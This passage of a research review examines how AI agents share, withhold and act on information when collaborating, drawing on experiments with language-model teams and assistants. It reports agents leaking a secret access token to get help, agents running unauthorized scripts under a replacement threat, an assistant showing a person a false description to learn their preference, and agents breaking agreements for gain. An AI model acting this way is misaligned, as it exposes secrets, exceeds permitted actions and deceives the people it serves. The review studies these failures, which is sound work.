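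Karabag and colleagues then had three copies of a model play 100 games against GPT-5 as the chameleon:

| Model on the team | Team identified the chameleon | Identified chameleon guessed the word | Team won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

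GPT-5 was the best at finding the chameleon but never won, because its hints always revealed the word. Every team did much worse than the 23% win rate available from a hint that reveals nothing, so the models revealed too much. The theory doesn't show how well a team could do with the best compromise between concealing and revealing. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents may also give up a secret in return for help. In a November 2026 experiment by the AI Alignment Foundation, agents were told to keep secret an access token, which works like a password. They posted it in 1 of 43 ordinary trials (2%) and in 27 of 181 trials in which help was conditional (15%). The Foundation calls the result preliminary, and the rate for ordinary trials is very uncertain because it rests on a single leak. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes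 the agents as cheap coding models that leaked tokens to finish stalled tasks. Sharing the token may look cooperative to an agent that is thinking only about its task, but anyone who reads the post can use the token.

Short tests may underestimate how often agents violate privacy. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network of thousands of agents and found that privacy violations increased when they tested agents over several turns of social interaction instead of one.

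### Partners who also compete

Exact information can help partners find a good deal, but it can also help them fight over the deal if each wants a larger share. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as traders instructed to maximise their own gains. Both sides gain if a trade goes through, but they have opposite interests over the terms.

In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price at the same time. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price and so on, and a pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and it costs the seller 60. If the buyer bids 85 and the seller asks for 75, they trade at 80 and together gain 40. If the seller learns the buyer's value and the buyer learns the seller's cost, the seller may ask for 95 while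 the buyer bids only 65. They then don't trade and lose the gain of 40.

In the other setting shown below, two traders exchange goods through conversation. With *coarse* information, a trader there knows how the other side ranks the goods. In the auction, a trader knows how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. *Full* information adds the exact figures. Each model traded with copies of itself, and the scores are percentages of the largest possible total gain.

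| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

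The auction losses came almost entirely from the prices that sellers asked and buyers offered. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with either kind of information, the pairs formed by the auction could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But with full information, sellers set their asking prices further above their costs and most buyers offered less, so more of these pairs failed to trade.

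In the exchange of goods, models that already found good trades from rankings had little to learn from exact values, and some used them to demand more. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the traders' combined gain. In markets that gave the second trader more room for such demands, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 of these counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. The second trader's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum combined gain, while the first trader's fell by 22.5. Models such as GPT-6 Luna, which had been missing good trades with rankings, benefited from exact values despite making more of these demands.

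Exact values also became more useful as the task became harder. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, full information raised the total gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's total gain rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

Full information can make agreements more common but less fair. When a buyer and a seller haggled over one item with a limit of four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. But the balance score for those agreements, which is 1 for an equal split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A split of about 94 to 6 would score 0.24.

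Withholding everything would be a mistake, because the traders needed enough information to find a good deal. The models that were already good at finding one did better without the exact figures. Another solution is to give the figures to a mediator whose only goal is to maximise the total. When Erdogan and colleagues did this in the exchange of goods, full information led to nearly the best possible results, although direct negotiation in the same markets had gone better with coarse information.

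### Teams whose members care how they look

Partners may also disagree about what to tell people outside the team. Onuchic and Ramos (2023), in *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, consider colleagues who produce a joint result that reflects differently on each of them. For example, a technically impressive product with poor packaging makes the engineer look good and the marketer look bad. The team chooses whether to publish the result, and an observer then judges each member.

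Suppose each member's part is good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0) with equal probability, independently of the other's. If either member can publish alone, silence means both parts were bad, since anyone with a good part would have published. The observer rates a silent team at 0, so members gain nothing by hiding a result.

If both members must agree to publish, the team publishes only when both parts are good. When the team stays silent, three cases are equally likely: only the engineer did well, only the marketer did well, or neither did. The observer can't tell whom to blame, so they rate each member at 1/3. A member with a bad part prefers this to the 0 they would get if the team published, so they veto publication. Onuchic and Ramos prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if and only if every member can publish alone.

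These vetoes leave each member's average reputation at ½, the same as with full disclosure, because it is 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise. The team can still benefit because the veto changes how hard people work. With full disclosure, an engineer gains no reputation by improving the marketer's part. When both must agree, a better marketing result makes a veto less likely, so the engineer has a reason to help. Onuchic and Ramos show that requiring consensus encourages effort better when each member's work mainly improves a colleague's result, and that letting anyone publish does so better when that work mainly improves the member's own result.

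### Assistants with private views

An assistant may do best to hide information from the person it helps, even when both have exactly the same goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a Dec-POMDP in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The assistant *interferes* with the person's observations if it gives them a less informative view when it could have given a fuller one with the same effect on the world.

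In one example, a person wants to install a version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. The person sees a list of versions but doesn't know which ones will work with their other software. The assistant knows, but it can only remove versions from the list. If the list has six versions and two would work, a person choosing at random succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four that wouldn't work, the person always succeeds.

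Someone who knows the assistant's rule for removing versions learns from the shorter list which versions will work, even though each removal looks like a loss of information on its own. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies never interferes, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole strategy instead of each action. They also prove that the assistant need not remove anything if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, or if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. These results assume that the person responds optimally.

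People make mistakes, however, and this gives the assistant another reason to withhold. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is its expected value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1:

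- After reading the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4. They choose it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 98.2%, so they earn 3.93 on average.
- After reading the manual, they choose the better setting 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. They earn (0.73 + 6.99)/2 = 3.86 on average.

The summary does slightly better because the person never learns that the choice hardly matters, and so doesn't become careless about it. But by the same formula, the manual is better when β is below about 0.77, since someone who makes many mistakes gains more from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes. Their proof doesn't show that such games are common, and their formula doesn't include the effort of reading a long manual.

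Their simulation shows what the assistant gives up by hiding things. A person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for two of the products and can hide any product from the person. These are the exact average payoffs for two extreme kinds of people when the assistant hides the products that look worst to it:

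| Products hidden | Person picks a visible product at random | Person picks the visible product with the highest first number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant should leave only one product visible if the person chooses at random, in effect making the choice itself. If the person chooses carefully, it should hide just one product, because hiding more makes less use of what the person knows. When the assistant has no private information, each product it hides lowers a careful person's payoff.

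An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers designed for ordinary processing, and the assistant makes one look designed for graphics so that the choice reveals which kind the person prefers. This is harder to defend because the person sees a false description. It is also unnecessary if the person can state the preference.

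### Telling useful withholding from failure

To find out whether an agent was right to withhold a fact, one can run the same tasks again with the fact added to the conversation and compare the team's average result, after subtracting the cost of the message. Three of the experiments described so far come close to doing this:

| Experiment | Without the added information | With it | Withholding was |
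|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on 18 hidden-profile tasks | 3.7% | 92.6% | A failure |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in the auction | 94.6% | 64.1% | Useful |
| DarkForest on science questions | 40.0% | 36.7% | Possibly useful |

The comparison needs a second part, because an agent can pass it by accident. Singapore and Korea AISIs (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, point out that an agent that fails its task may look safe because it leaks nothing. Testers should therefore score the task and the secrecy separately, and include cases in which the agent ought to share the fact. An agent that tells an ally but not an opponent is withholding the fact on purpose, while one that tells neither may not have recognised that the fact matters.

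Even if adding the fact lowers the team's result, withholding it may not be the best option. Showing the person the full list of CUDA versions lowers their chance of success, but showing it with a note about which versions work does not, and lets them check the assistant's advice. The tester should therefore also try adding an explanation, using a private channel or going through a mediator, and count withholding as useful only if it also does better than these alternatives.

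## Why do true messages sometimes fail to help the partner?

A message can be true and well meant but still not help the partner choose a move. Suppose Ada is about to make the first move in the four-square maze, and Ben tells her, "I can't leave the start square." This is true, because his walls block both ways out. But Ada is going to move the token off that square herself, and knowing about his walls there doesn't help her choose a direction. If he had said, "I can go down from the top-right square," she wouldn't have had to guess.

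The second message is relevant to Ada's choice and gives her enough information to make it. It also has to make sense from her side of the board. In the real board game, players face each other across an upright board, so the square at Ada's top right is at Ben's top left. If Ben called it "the top-left square", he would be correct from his side, but Ada would think he meant the start.

### Grice's maxims

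Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that conversation is usually a cooperative effort, and that listeners expect each remark to suit its purpose at that stage. He sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims. Ben could break any of them:

- **Quantity:** Say as much as the purpose requires, and no more. Ben says too little with "I can get in from one side" and too much if he lists every wall in a large maze.
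- **Quality:** Don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for. Ben breaks this maxim if he says he can go right from the bottom-left square.
- **Relation:** Be relevant. His remark about the start square isn't.
- **Manner:** Be clear, brief and orderly. "I can go down from there" is no use if Ada can't tell where "there" is.

Grice compared talking with other kinds of help. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

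According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice's maxims of conversation often conflict. In one of his examples, a traveller asks where a friend lives and hears, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague for planning a visit, but the speaker may be unable to say more without guessing. The traveller can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town.

Listeners make such inferences all the time. If a driver is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver assumes the garage is open, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. Similarly, Ada can take Ben's sentence about the top-right square as a suggestion to go there. But this habit can mislead her if she assumes that his remark about the start square has a point and finds one he never intended.

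### Building common ground

Even a well-chosen message doesn't help until the partner understands it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term *grounding* for the process by which people make sure of this. The speaker presents a message, and the partner gives some evidence of having understood it. Only then can the two treat the message as common ground.

Evidence that a listener has understood may be an "uh huh", continued attention or a next step that fits. If Ada moves immediately after Ben's sentence, she has probably understood it. If she asks, "Top right as I see it?", she has started to repair a possible misunderstanding.

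Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, propose that partners repair, expand or replace a description until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low. It can therefore make sense for a speaker to offer a rough description and let the listener fix it. In a conversation that Clark and Brennan quote, someone unsure of a name mentions "a man called Annegra?", the listener supplies "Allegra", and the story continues. People take more care when details must be exact. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

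How much an agent should check its understanding depends on how much a mistake would waste. Suppose each message takes a turn, and Ada has a probability e of misunderstanding Ben and making the wrong first move, which wastes four turns. Without a check, she wastes 4e turns on average. If she repeats his message back and he corrects her only when she is wrong, the check takes 1 + e turns on average, so it is worthwhile only if e is above one third. If messages take no turns, she should always check.

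*MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) was an early attempt to measure common ground between players. Pairs of people played 100 games in the block-based virtual world of Minecraft. Each player had part of the recipe for a target material, and in many games the two had different tools. Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered matching questions, such as what one of them was making then. Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground.

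Throughout a game, players agreed about 80% of the time on which materials they had finished. Their agreement on what a partner was currently making rose from about 12% to over 60%. When they disagreed about current tasks, they had talked less beforehand than when they agreed. Both players could see finished work, but they had to talk to learn each other's intentions.

### A formal test for messages

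VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, turned Grice's maxims into a mathematical definition. Let F be the facts that a message conveys, D the facts in the speaker's private view, and W the facts that already hold in the shared situation. The message is *fully actionable* if it meets two conditions:

1. Every fact in F is also in D, and at least one is not in W. The message is true and adds something.
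2. |F ∩ D| / |F ∪ (D \ W)| = 1, where the bars count facts and D \ W means the facts in D that are not in W. The listener can recover everything in the speaker's view that the shared situation doesn't yet show.

VanderHoeven and colleagues argue that a message meets both conditions only if it follows all four maxims. A false or irrelevant message fails the first condition, so they expect it to lead to moves the listener can't carry out. An incomplete or ambiguous message lowers the fraction, so they expect it to lead to moves that are possible but wrong.

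The maze shows a weakness in the second condition, which can give a less useful message a higher score. Ben has four private facts, one for each passage. "I can't leave the start square" conveys two of them and scores ½. "I can go down from the top-right square" conveys one and scores ¼, although it is the only one Ada needs. Ben would have to describe all four passages to score 1. The fraction measures how much of the speaker's private information the message conveys, whereas Grice's maxim of quantity depends on what the listener needs.

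The definition suits the researchers' own task better, where the listener eventually needs nearly all the information. Three Directors each see one side of a block structure, and a Builder has to reproduce it on a board that everyone can see. On each of 20 turns, the Directors give instructions, and the Builder follows one of them by placing or removing a block. The Builder can also ask for clarification.

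### What happened when messages broke a maxim

A single Builder that saw all three views and received a short list of suitable moves each turn finished over 90% of the structure. When three Directors and a Builder all saw everything but had to coordinate through instructions, they added only 10 percentage points to a partly built structure with GPT-4.1-mini and 16 with GPT-5.4-mini. The gains fell to 6 and 8 points when the views were private and GPT-4.1-mini was the Builder.

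Most of the loss appeared before anyone's information was private. However, only the lone Builder received the list of suitable moves, which exaggerates the effect of having to communicate.

VanderHoeven and colleagues then looked at what happened after messages that broke each maxim:

- **Quality:** The more often Directors got a block's colour, size and layer right, the more often the Builder's move succeeded. A stronger Builder could often make a legal move from a wrong description, but the move was no more likely to be correct.
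- **Relation:** Some Directors kept giving instructions about a side that was already complete. Builders that followed them failed more often.
- **Quantity:** Longer messages from an untrained Qwen3.5-9B led to more failed moves when GPT-4.1-mini was the Builder. Length had no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini.
- **Manner:** Two instructions in one message made almost no difference.

The researchers conclude that breaking the maxim of quality does the most harm, followed by relation, quantity and manner. But they ranked the maxims by statistical significance, which depends on the amount of data and noise as well as the size of the effect. They also measured quantity only by length and manner only by double instructions. The evidence that false and irrelevant instructions do harm is stronger than the evidence for the exact order.

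(Grice used "flout" for breaking a maxim openly, in order to imply something, as in irony. The Directors' lapses are accidental, so he would have called them violations.)

Interpreting messages more carefully helped in one case. VanderHoeven and colleagues gave the Builder a tool that estimated how far each possible move would advance the structure, and told it to consider how well each instruction followed the maxims. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Directors, the tool alone produced a gain of 5.8 points, and adding the advice raised the gain to 8.7. Adding the advice made no clear difference with GPT-5.4-mini as the Directors, perhaps because their instructions needed less interpretation. The advice didn't help without the tool.

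Training the speakers also helped. The researchers collected about 6,200 pairs of messages, each with one that the Builder had followed and one that it hadn't, and trained Qwen to prefer the messages that were followed. Its instructions then led to fewer failed moves and were about as useful as those of GPT-5.4-mini.

### When agreements fall apart

An agent can read a clear message and still not act on it later. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies this in 720 games between pairs of language models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash). In each game, two agents buy materials for their private projects from a shared supply. In each of four rounds, they send up to five messages each and then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, both earn nothing.

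The agents' interests conflict in many of these games, but in the most cooperative ones, both can earn their individual maximum if they coordinate. Even in those games, pairs earned only 57% of the best possible total when they couldn't talk and 87% when they could. All three models could solve every scenario alone when they had full information, so the remaining loss came from difficulty working together.

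Yao and colleagues identify four problems. Agents had no shared history in the first round or with a new partner. They stuck to early proposals, split materials equally when an unequal split would have earned more, or agreed on a plan and then ordered something else. In some cases, an agent proposed a split and then worked out a new order from scratch, with no sign that it remembered its proposal.

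In other cases, the agent broke the agreement after finding an order that would earn it more. That could be self-interest, which a shared payoff would remove, but forgetting would still be a problem.

To see how much private information contributed, the researchers showed each agent its partner's projects before the conversation. They did this for 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini:

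| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible total earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best possible result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds in which they ordered too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with a mistaken view of the partner or plan | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with a wasteful equal split | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
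| Poor but valid orders repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Sharing the facts almost eliminated mistaken views and wasteful equal splits, but it hardly affected broken agreements. Agents also became more likely to stick with a poor plan. (A language model identified the mistaken views and broken agreements, and it agreed only moderately well with human judges.)

Agents corrected their orders more reliably after a clear failure. Across all the games where the scenario stayed the same, they almost never repeated an order that had exceeded the supply, but they repeated 29% of the orders that had gone through and earned less than they could have. Keeping the same partner helped GPT-5 mini and Qwen, but not Claude. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents need a way to hold each other to their commitments, but they didn't test one.

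### Turning messages into commitments

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for agents in Minecraft. In each message, the sender states what it will do and what it wants its partner to do next. Ada would say, "I go right, then you go down."

In one task, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them has to make it. If the job is B's, A should hand over planks. If it is A's, A should hand over the finished table. The agents proceed as follows:

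1. A proposes its own steps and B's.
2. B plans the steps that A requested. In a version with feedback, it can also accept, reject or suggest a change based on what it knows.
3. A program checks that the two plans agree on who does what, what changes hands and in what order. If they do, it records a commitment.
4. A has to deliver the item. B's part becomes due only when the program confirms that B has received it.
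5. The program checks that B has finished, and separately whether the result meets the original order.

With a small trained model, both this system and agents that conversed freely completed all 128 test cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system completed all 768 trials, and the freely conversing agents completed 766. The system's main advantage was speed, largely because its messages used a compact code. The freely conversing agents also had to settle on a commitment before acting, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of commitments.

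Agents can also commit to the wrong plan. Zhu and colleagues replaced B's feedback with feedback for the opposite assignment. The agents carried out all 403 commitments they made, but none of the 480 trials succeeded, compared with 87% when the feedback was correct. In another test, where the agents chose a plan from a written description, 2,181 of the 2,198 failures after a commitment came from carrying out the wrong plan. The checks can catch a broken commitment, but agents that misunderstand the task can still keep every commitment they make.

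### Language, perception or reasoning?

When two agents fail, the wording of their messages may not be to blame. One may have misread what it saw, or drawn the wrong conclusion from a clear reply. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, sorted such failures in 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o. This is an old model, released in 2024, so the results say more about the kinds of failure than about how often current models fail. The pairs succeeded 60.5% of the time:

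| Task | What the agents do | Success | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram | One describes four abstract figures, and the other picks them out | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees a map and guides the other around obstacles | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | One places X's and the other O's to match a pattern that both see | 73% | 80% |
| Scene | Each sees a picture with different objects missing, and they find the differences | 80% | 88% |

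GPT-4o also read the transcripts and listed 1,621 errors, which the researchers grouped by similarity into six types. The last column below roughly sorts these types by the kind of skill that failed. Hernandez and Wilson instead group the first two types under perception, the next two under adaptation and the last two under coordination.

| Type of error | Share | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
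| Visual interpretation | 5.6% | An agent misreads the symbols in a grid | Perception |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | A guide sends its partner into an obstacle shown on the map | Reasoning |
| Progress tracking | 15.1% | A guide tries another blocked move instead of planning around earlier failures | Reasoning |
| Feedback integration | 21.2% | An agent resubmits a sequence that the game has already rejected | Reasoning |
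| Verification | 34.7% | Both agents declare success although a tool reports a remaining difference | Reasoning |
| Grounding | 17.4% | An agent describes missing objects as "some items near the towel" | Language |

By this count, only about one error in six comes mainly from language. The true share may be higher, since a vague description can cause errors that look like poor reasoning. Nearly two thirds of the feedback errors came from the tangram task, in which agents must describe shapes that have no names. An agent given a poor description may go back to a rejected answer because it has no better idea.

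The most common errors weren't always the most damaging. Verification errors appeared in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of failed ones, perhaps because successful agents checked their work more often and so had more chances to make this error. Feedback errors appeared in 78.5% of failed conversations but only 21.5% of successful ones. Only 37% of the conversations still going at turn 12 eventually succeeded.

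The extra instructions addressed all six types of error. They told agents to treat first impressions as guesses, say what each piece of feedback meant, never resubmit a failed answer, and change strategy after two failures. They also asked for descriptions with several distinguishing features. Overall success rose to 70.5%. The gain was statistically significant for the four tasks together but not for any single task. The researchers didn't test the instructions separately to find out which ones helped.

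### Replacing one skill at a time

Another way to find the source of failure is to let a program take over one skill and see whether the team improves. Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller (2025) did this in *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game*, using a game called Traveling Adventurers. Two players plan a route that visits every room in a house once and returns to the start. Each passage between rooms holds coins for both players, but each player sees only their own. They want the route with the most coins in total.

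The basic agent, which used GPT-4o, often forgot what the players had told each other. In one case it believed that it had already shared its coin counts when it hadn't. The researchers added aids one after another. First, the agent kept a table of its partner's coins and updated it after every message. Next came lists of the rooms on the agreed route and the rooms still to visit, which replaced its log of past actions. Finally, an exact solver calculated the best way to complete the route from the coins in both tables. Each version played 100 games with a copy of itself:

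| Version | Valid route | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 71% | 28% |
| With a table of the partner's coins | 65% | 25% |
| With lists of rooms as well | 86% | 17% |
| With the solver as well | 98% | 45% |

Tracking the partner's information made no clear difference until the agent also had a solver program to reason with that information, which suggests that reasoning is a major weakness. But the pairs still missed the best route in more than half of their games, even though the solver always finds the best route for the numbers it receives.

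Part of the remaining problem probably comes from the conversation. The solver counts any unknown number of coins as zero, and it can't change the part of the route the players have already agreed on. The agents nearly always suggested one room at a time, so they could settle the first rooms before they had exchanged enough numbers to choose well. The program that filled in the table also had trouble with phrases such as "from there" when it didn't know which room the partner meant.

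With human partners, the version with the solver found the best route in 20% of 50 games, compared with 10% for GPT-4o alone, a difference of only five games.

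## What should an agent do when its partner rejects a proposed action?

Suppose Ada has moved the token to the bottom-left square and asks Ben to go right. He answers, "No." He isn't holding out for a better deal, but his refusal can still mean several things, and each calls for a different response:

| Meaning | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The action is impossible | Ben has a wall there | Remember the wall and plan another route |
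| The action is unwise | Only Ben can see the treasure, and it lies the other way | Ask what he knows, then plan again |
| The action is unwanted | A travel agent suggests an early flight, and the customer hates getting up early | Learn the preference and offer something else |
| The partner misunderstood | Ben thinks that Ada means her right, not his | Rephrase the request |

The reason for a rejection also affects whether the same request could succeed later. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes five tests, proposed by Briggs and Scheutz, that a robot can apply before it adopts a command. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether its role obliges it to, and whether the task would break any norm. A robot that is only busy may accept the same request later, but one that objects on principle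 probably won't.

### A planner that remembers refusals

The maze agent built by Chen, Fried and Topcu treats every refusal as a wall. On each of its turns, it does the following:

1. **Translation.** GPT-3.5 turns the person's latest message into one of the nine flags.
2. **Search.** The agent plays 100 imaginary games from the current square and stores the results in two trees, one for each player's point of view. For its own turns, it considers only moves it knows it can make. For its partner's turns, it considers every move except those the partner has refused at that square.
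3. **Choice of move.** It makes the move that it tried most often in the search. If several moves tie and the person has suggested one of them, it picks that one.
4. **Reply.** It usually asks the person to make whichever next move looks best, leaving out any that the person has refused there. If the person has suggested a move that the agent can't make, it refuses and explains that there is a wall in that direction. If the person has asked a question, GPT-3.5 writes a short answer.

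When the agent's human partner refuses a requested move, the agent adds the move to its list of refused moves for that square. The list starts empty, so the agent initially assumes that its partner can go anywhere.

The search divides its 100 games between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried by giving each move a score of T/N + √2 × √(ln Nₚ / N), where T is the total reward from games that used the move, N is the number of those games, and Nₚ is the number of games that reached the position before the move. The first term is the move's average reward, and the second is a bonus that is larger for moves tried less often. After 100 games, a move tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and a move tried five times gets 1.36.

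### The planner in the four-square maze

Let Ada be the agent and Ben the person. At the start, Ada finds two plans that seem to take two turns: she goes right and Ben goes down, or she goes down and Ben goes right. If Ben has already suggested going right, his suggestion breaks the tie and they finish in two turns. If he hasn't, the game might go like this:

1. Ada moves down and asks Ben to go right.
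2. Ben refuses because of the wall, and passes. Ada records that he can't go right from the bottom left.
3. Ada can move up herself, or pass and hope that Ben can. Both plans seem to need four more turns. She moves up and asks Ben to go right from there.
4. Ben refuses again and passes. Ada records that he can't go right from the top left.
5. Ada moves right and asks Ben to go down.
6. Ben moves down and reaches the treasure.

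Without the record, Ada could get stuck after step 2. Passing and letting Ben go right would still seem like her best plan, and she could choose it again on every turn.

(This trace leaves out a delay. In the published pseudocode, the agent updates its record after the search, so a refusal doesn't affect the search until the agent's following turn.)

### The experiment with 150 people

Chen, Fried and Topcu recruited 150 people to play five rounds on the 9×9 maze. Each person played with another person, with the agent, or with a silent version that used the same planner but couldn't exchange messages. Pairs with the talking agent needed fewer turns than pairs with the silent one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Pairs of people were more efficient than pairs that included either version of the agent.

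The silent agent presumably had the problem described above, since it couldn't receive refusals. Many people gave up on it. The researchers collected 48 first rounds with the silent agent but only 28 fifth rounds, compared with 45 and 39 for the talking agent. If the people who struggled most were the most likely to leave, the results from the later rounds understate the benefit of talking.

The experiment doesn't show how much of that benefit came from remembering refusals, because the talking agent could also follow suggestions, make requests and answer questions.

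On conversations between people, GPT-3.5 chose 74.3% of the flags correctly but got only 53.3% of the next moves right when predicting them directly.

The agent sent an average of 17.6 messages per round, compared with 9.2 from its human partner and about 7.3 from each person when people played together. People rated their satisfaction with the talking agent at 2.8 out of 5, and with the silent one at 3.2. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that people enjoyed the extra messages.

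The agent's record matched the general layout of the person's walls, but it also contained walls that didn't exist. Chen, Fried and Topcu suggest that people made mistakes or that the language model misread them. The design allows two other explanations:

- In three of the rounds, only the person could see the treasure. Someone who refused a move because it led away from the treasure would also have created a wall in the record.
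- The pseudocode files a refusal under the square where the token is when the agent next plans. If the person refuses a move and then makes a different one, the wall ends up on the wrong square. The program itself may have handled this correctly.

In the fifth round, a long wall blocked the way to the treasure, and the talking agent did slightly worse than the silent one. Pairs of people did far better than both. The players had to coordinate several moves in advance, but the agent could request only one at a time. (The next section covers longer requests.)

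### A refusal is evidence, not proof

A less rigid agent would treat a refusal as evidence and update its belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben's way is blocked. If it is blocked, he refuses 95% of the time. If it is open, he still refuses 10% of the time, perhaps because he misreads the request. After a refusal, the probability that his way is blocked is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.285 / 0.355 ≈ 0.80.

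The maze agent in effect rounds this up to 1, and its algorithm has no step for removing a wall from the record. In the tabletop puzzle, where the game itself rejected wrong placements, this certainty would have been justified. A person's refusal is less reliable, and how much it should count depends on how often a partner refuses a move that is actually open:

| What Ada hears | Chance of hearing it if the way is open | Probability that the way is blocked |
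|---|---|---|
| A refusal through an unreliable translator | 30% | 0.58 |
| A refusal through a fairly reliable one | 10% | 0.80 |
| Two such refusals with independent causes | 1% | 0.97 |
| "There is a wall" | 1% | 0.98 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that one refusal with a clear reason can be as informative as two without a reason. Ada learns less from two refusals if the same misunderstanding caused both.

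In their later version of the maze agent, Chen, Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed record with a probability that the partner can make each move. The agent updates this probability from what the partner does instead of what the partner says. The probability is α/(α + β), where α and β both start at 1. When the partner makes the move, α rises by c⁺. When the partner is at the square where the move starts and does something else, β rises by a smaller amount, c⁻. If c⁺ is 1.77 and c⁻ is 0.5, one observation raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the partner makes the move, or lowers it to 0.40 if the partner does something else.

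The planner then weighs each route by the probability that it is open, so one mistake no longer rules out a route. But the method ignores good evidence. Ada should be much more confident that Ben has a wall if he says so than if he simply goes another way. A better agent would use both his words and his actions, and weigh each by how reliable it is.

Language models don't necessarily weigh disagreement this way by themselves. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from a fictional second model along with its supposed accuracy. If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 56% by Bayes' rule, so it should keep its answer.

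Models including Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. They also tended to stick with their first choice when they could see it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. All these models are now old, and the task involved trivia, not joint action. Still, the results suggest that a model may give up a good plan too quickly after a partner rejects it, or stick with a bad plan because it proposed it.

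### Ask why, try again or plan around it

After a refusal, an agent can ask for the reason, repeat the proposal or find another plan. Suppose Ada's only other route is d turns longer than the one Ben refused, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that he refused by mistake. If a question and its answer take two turns, asking saves 0.2d turns on average before subtracting those two, so it is worthwhile only if d is more than ten. In the maze experiment, messages used no turns, so an agent there could ask every time.

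Asking is pointless if the answer can't change the plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, turn this idea into a measure called *regret*. They give each plan a loss between 0 and 1. This is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, or 1 if nobody can carry it out. The regret from not knowing a fact is

min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

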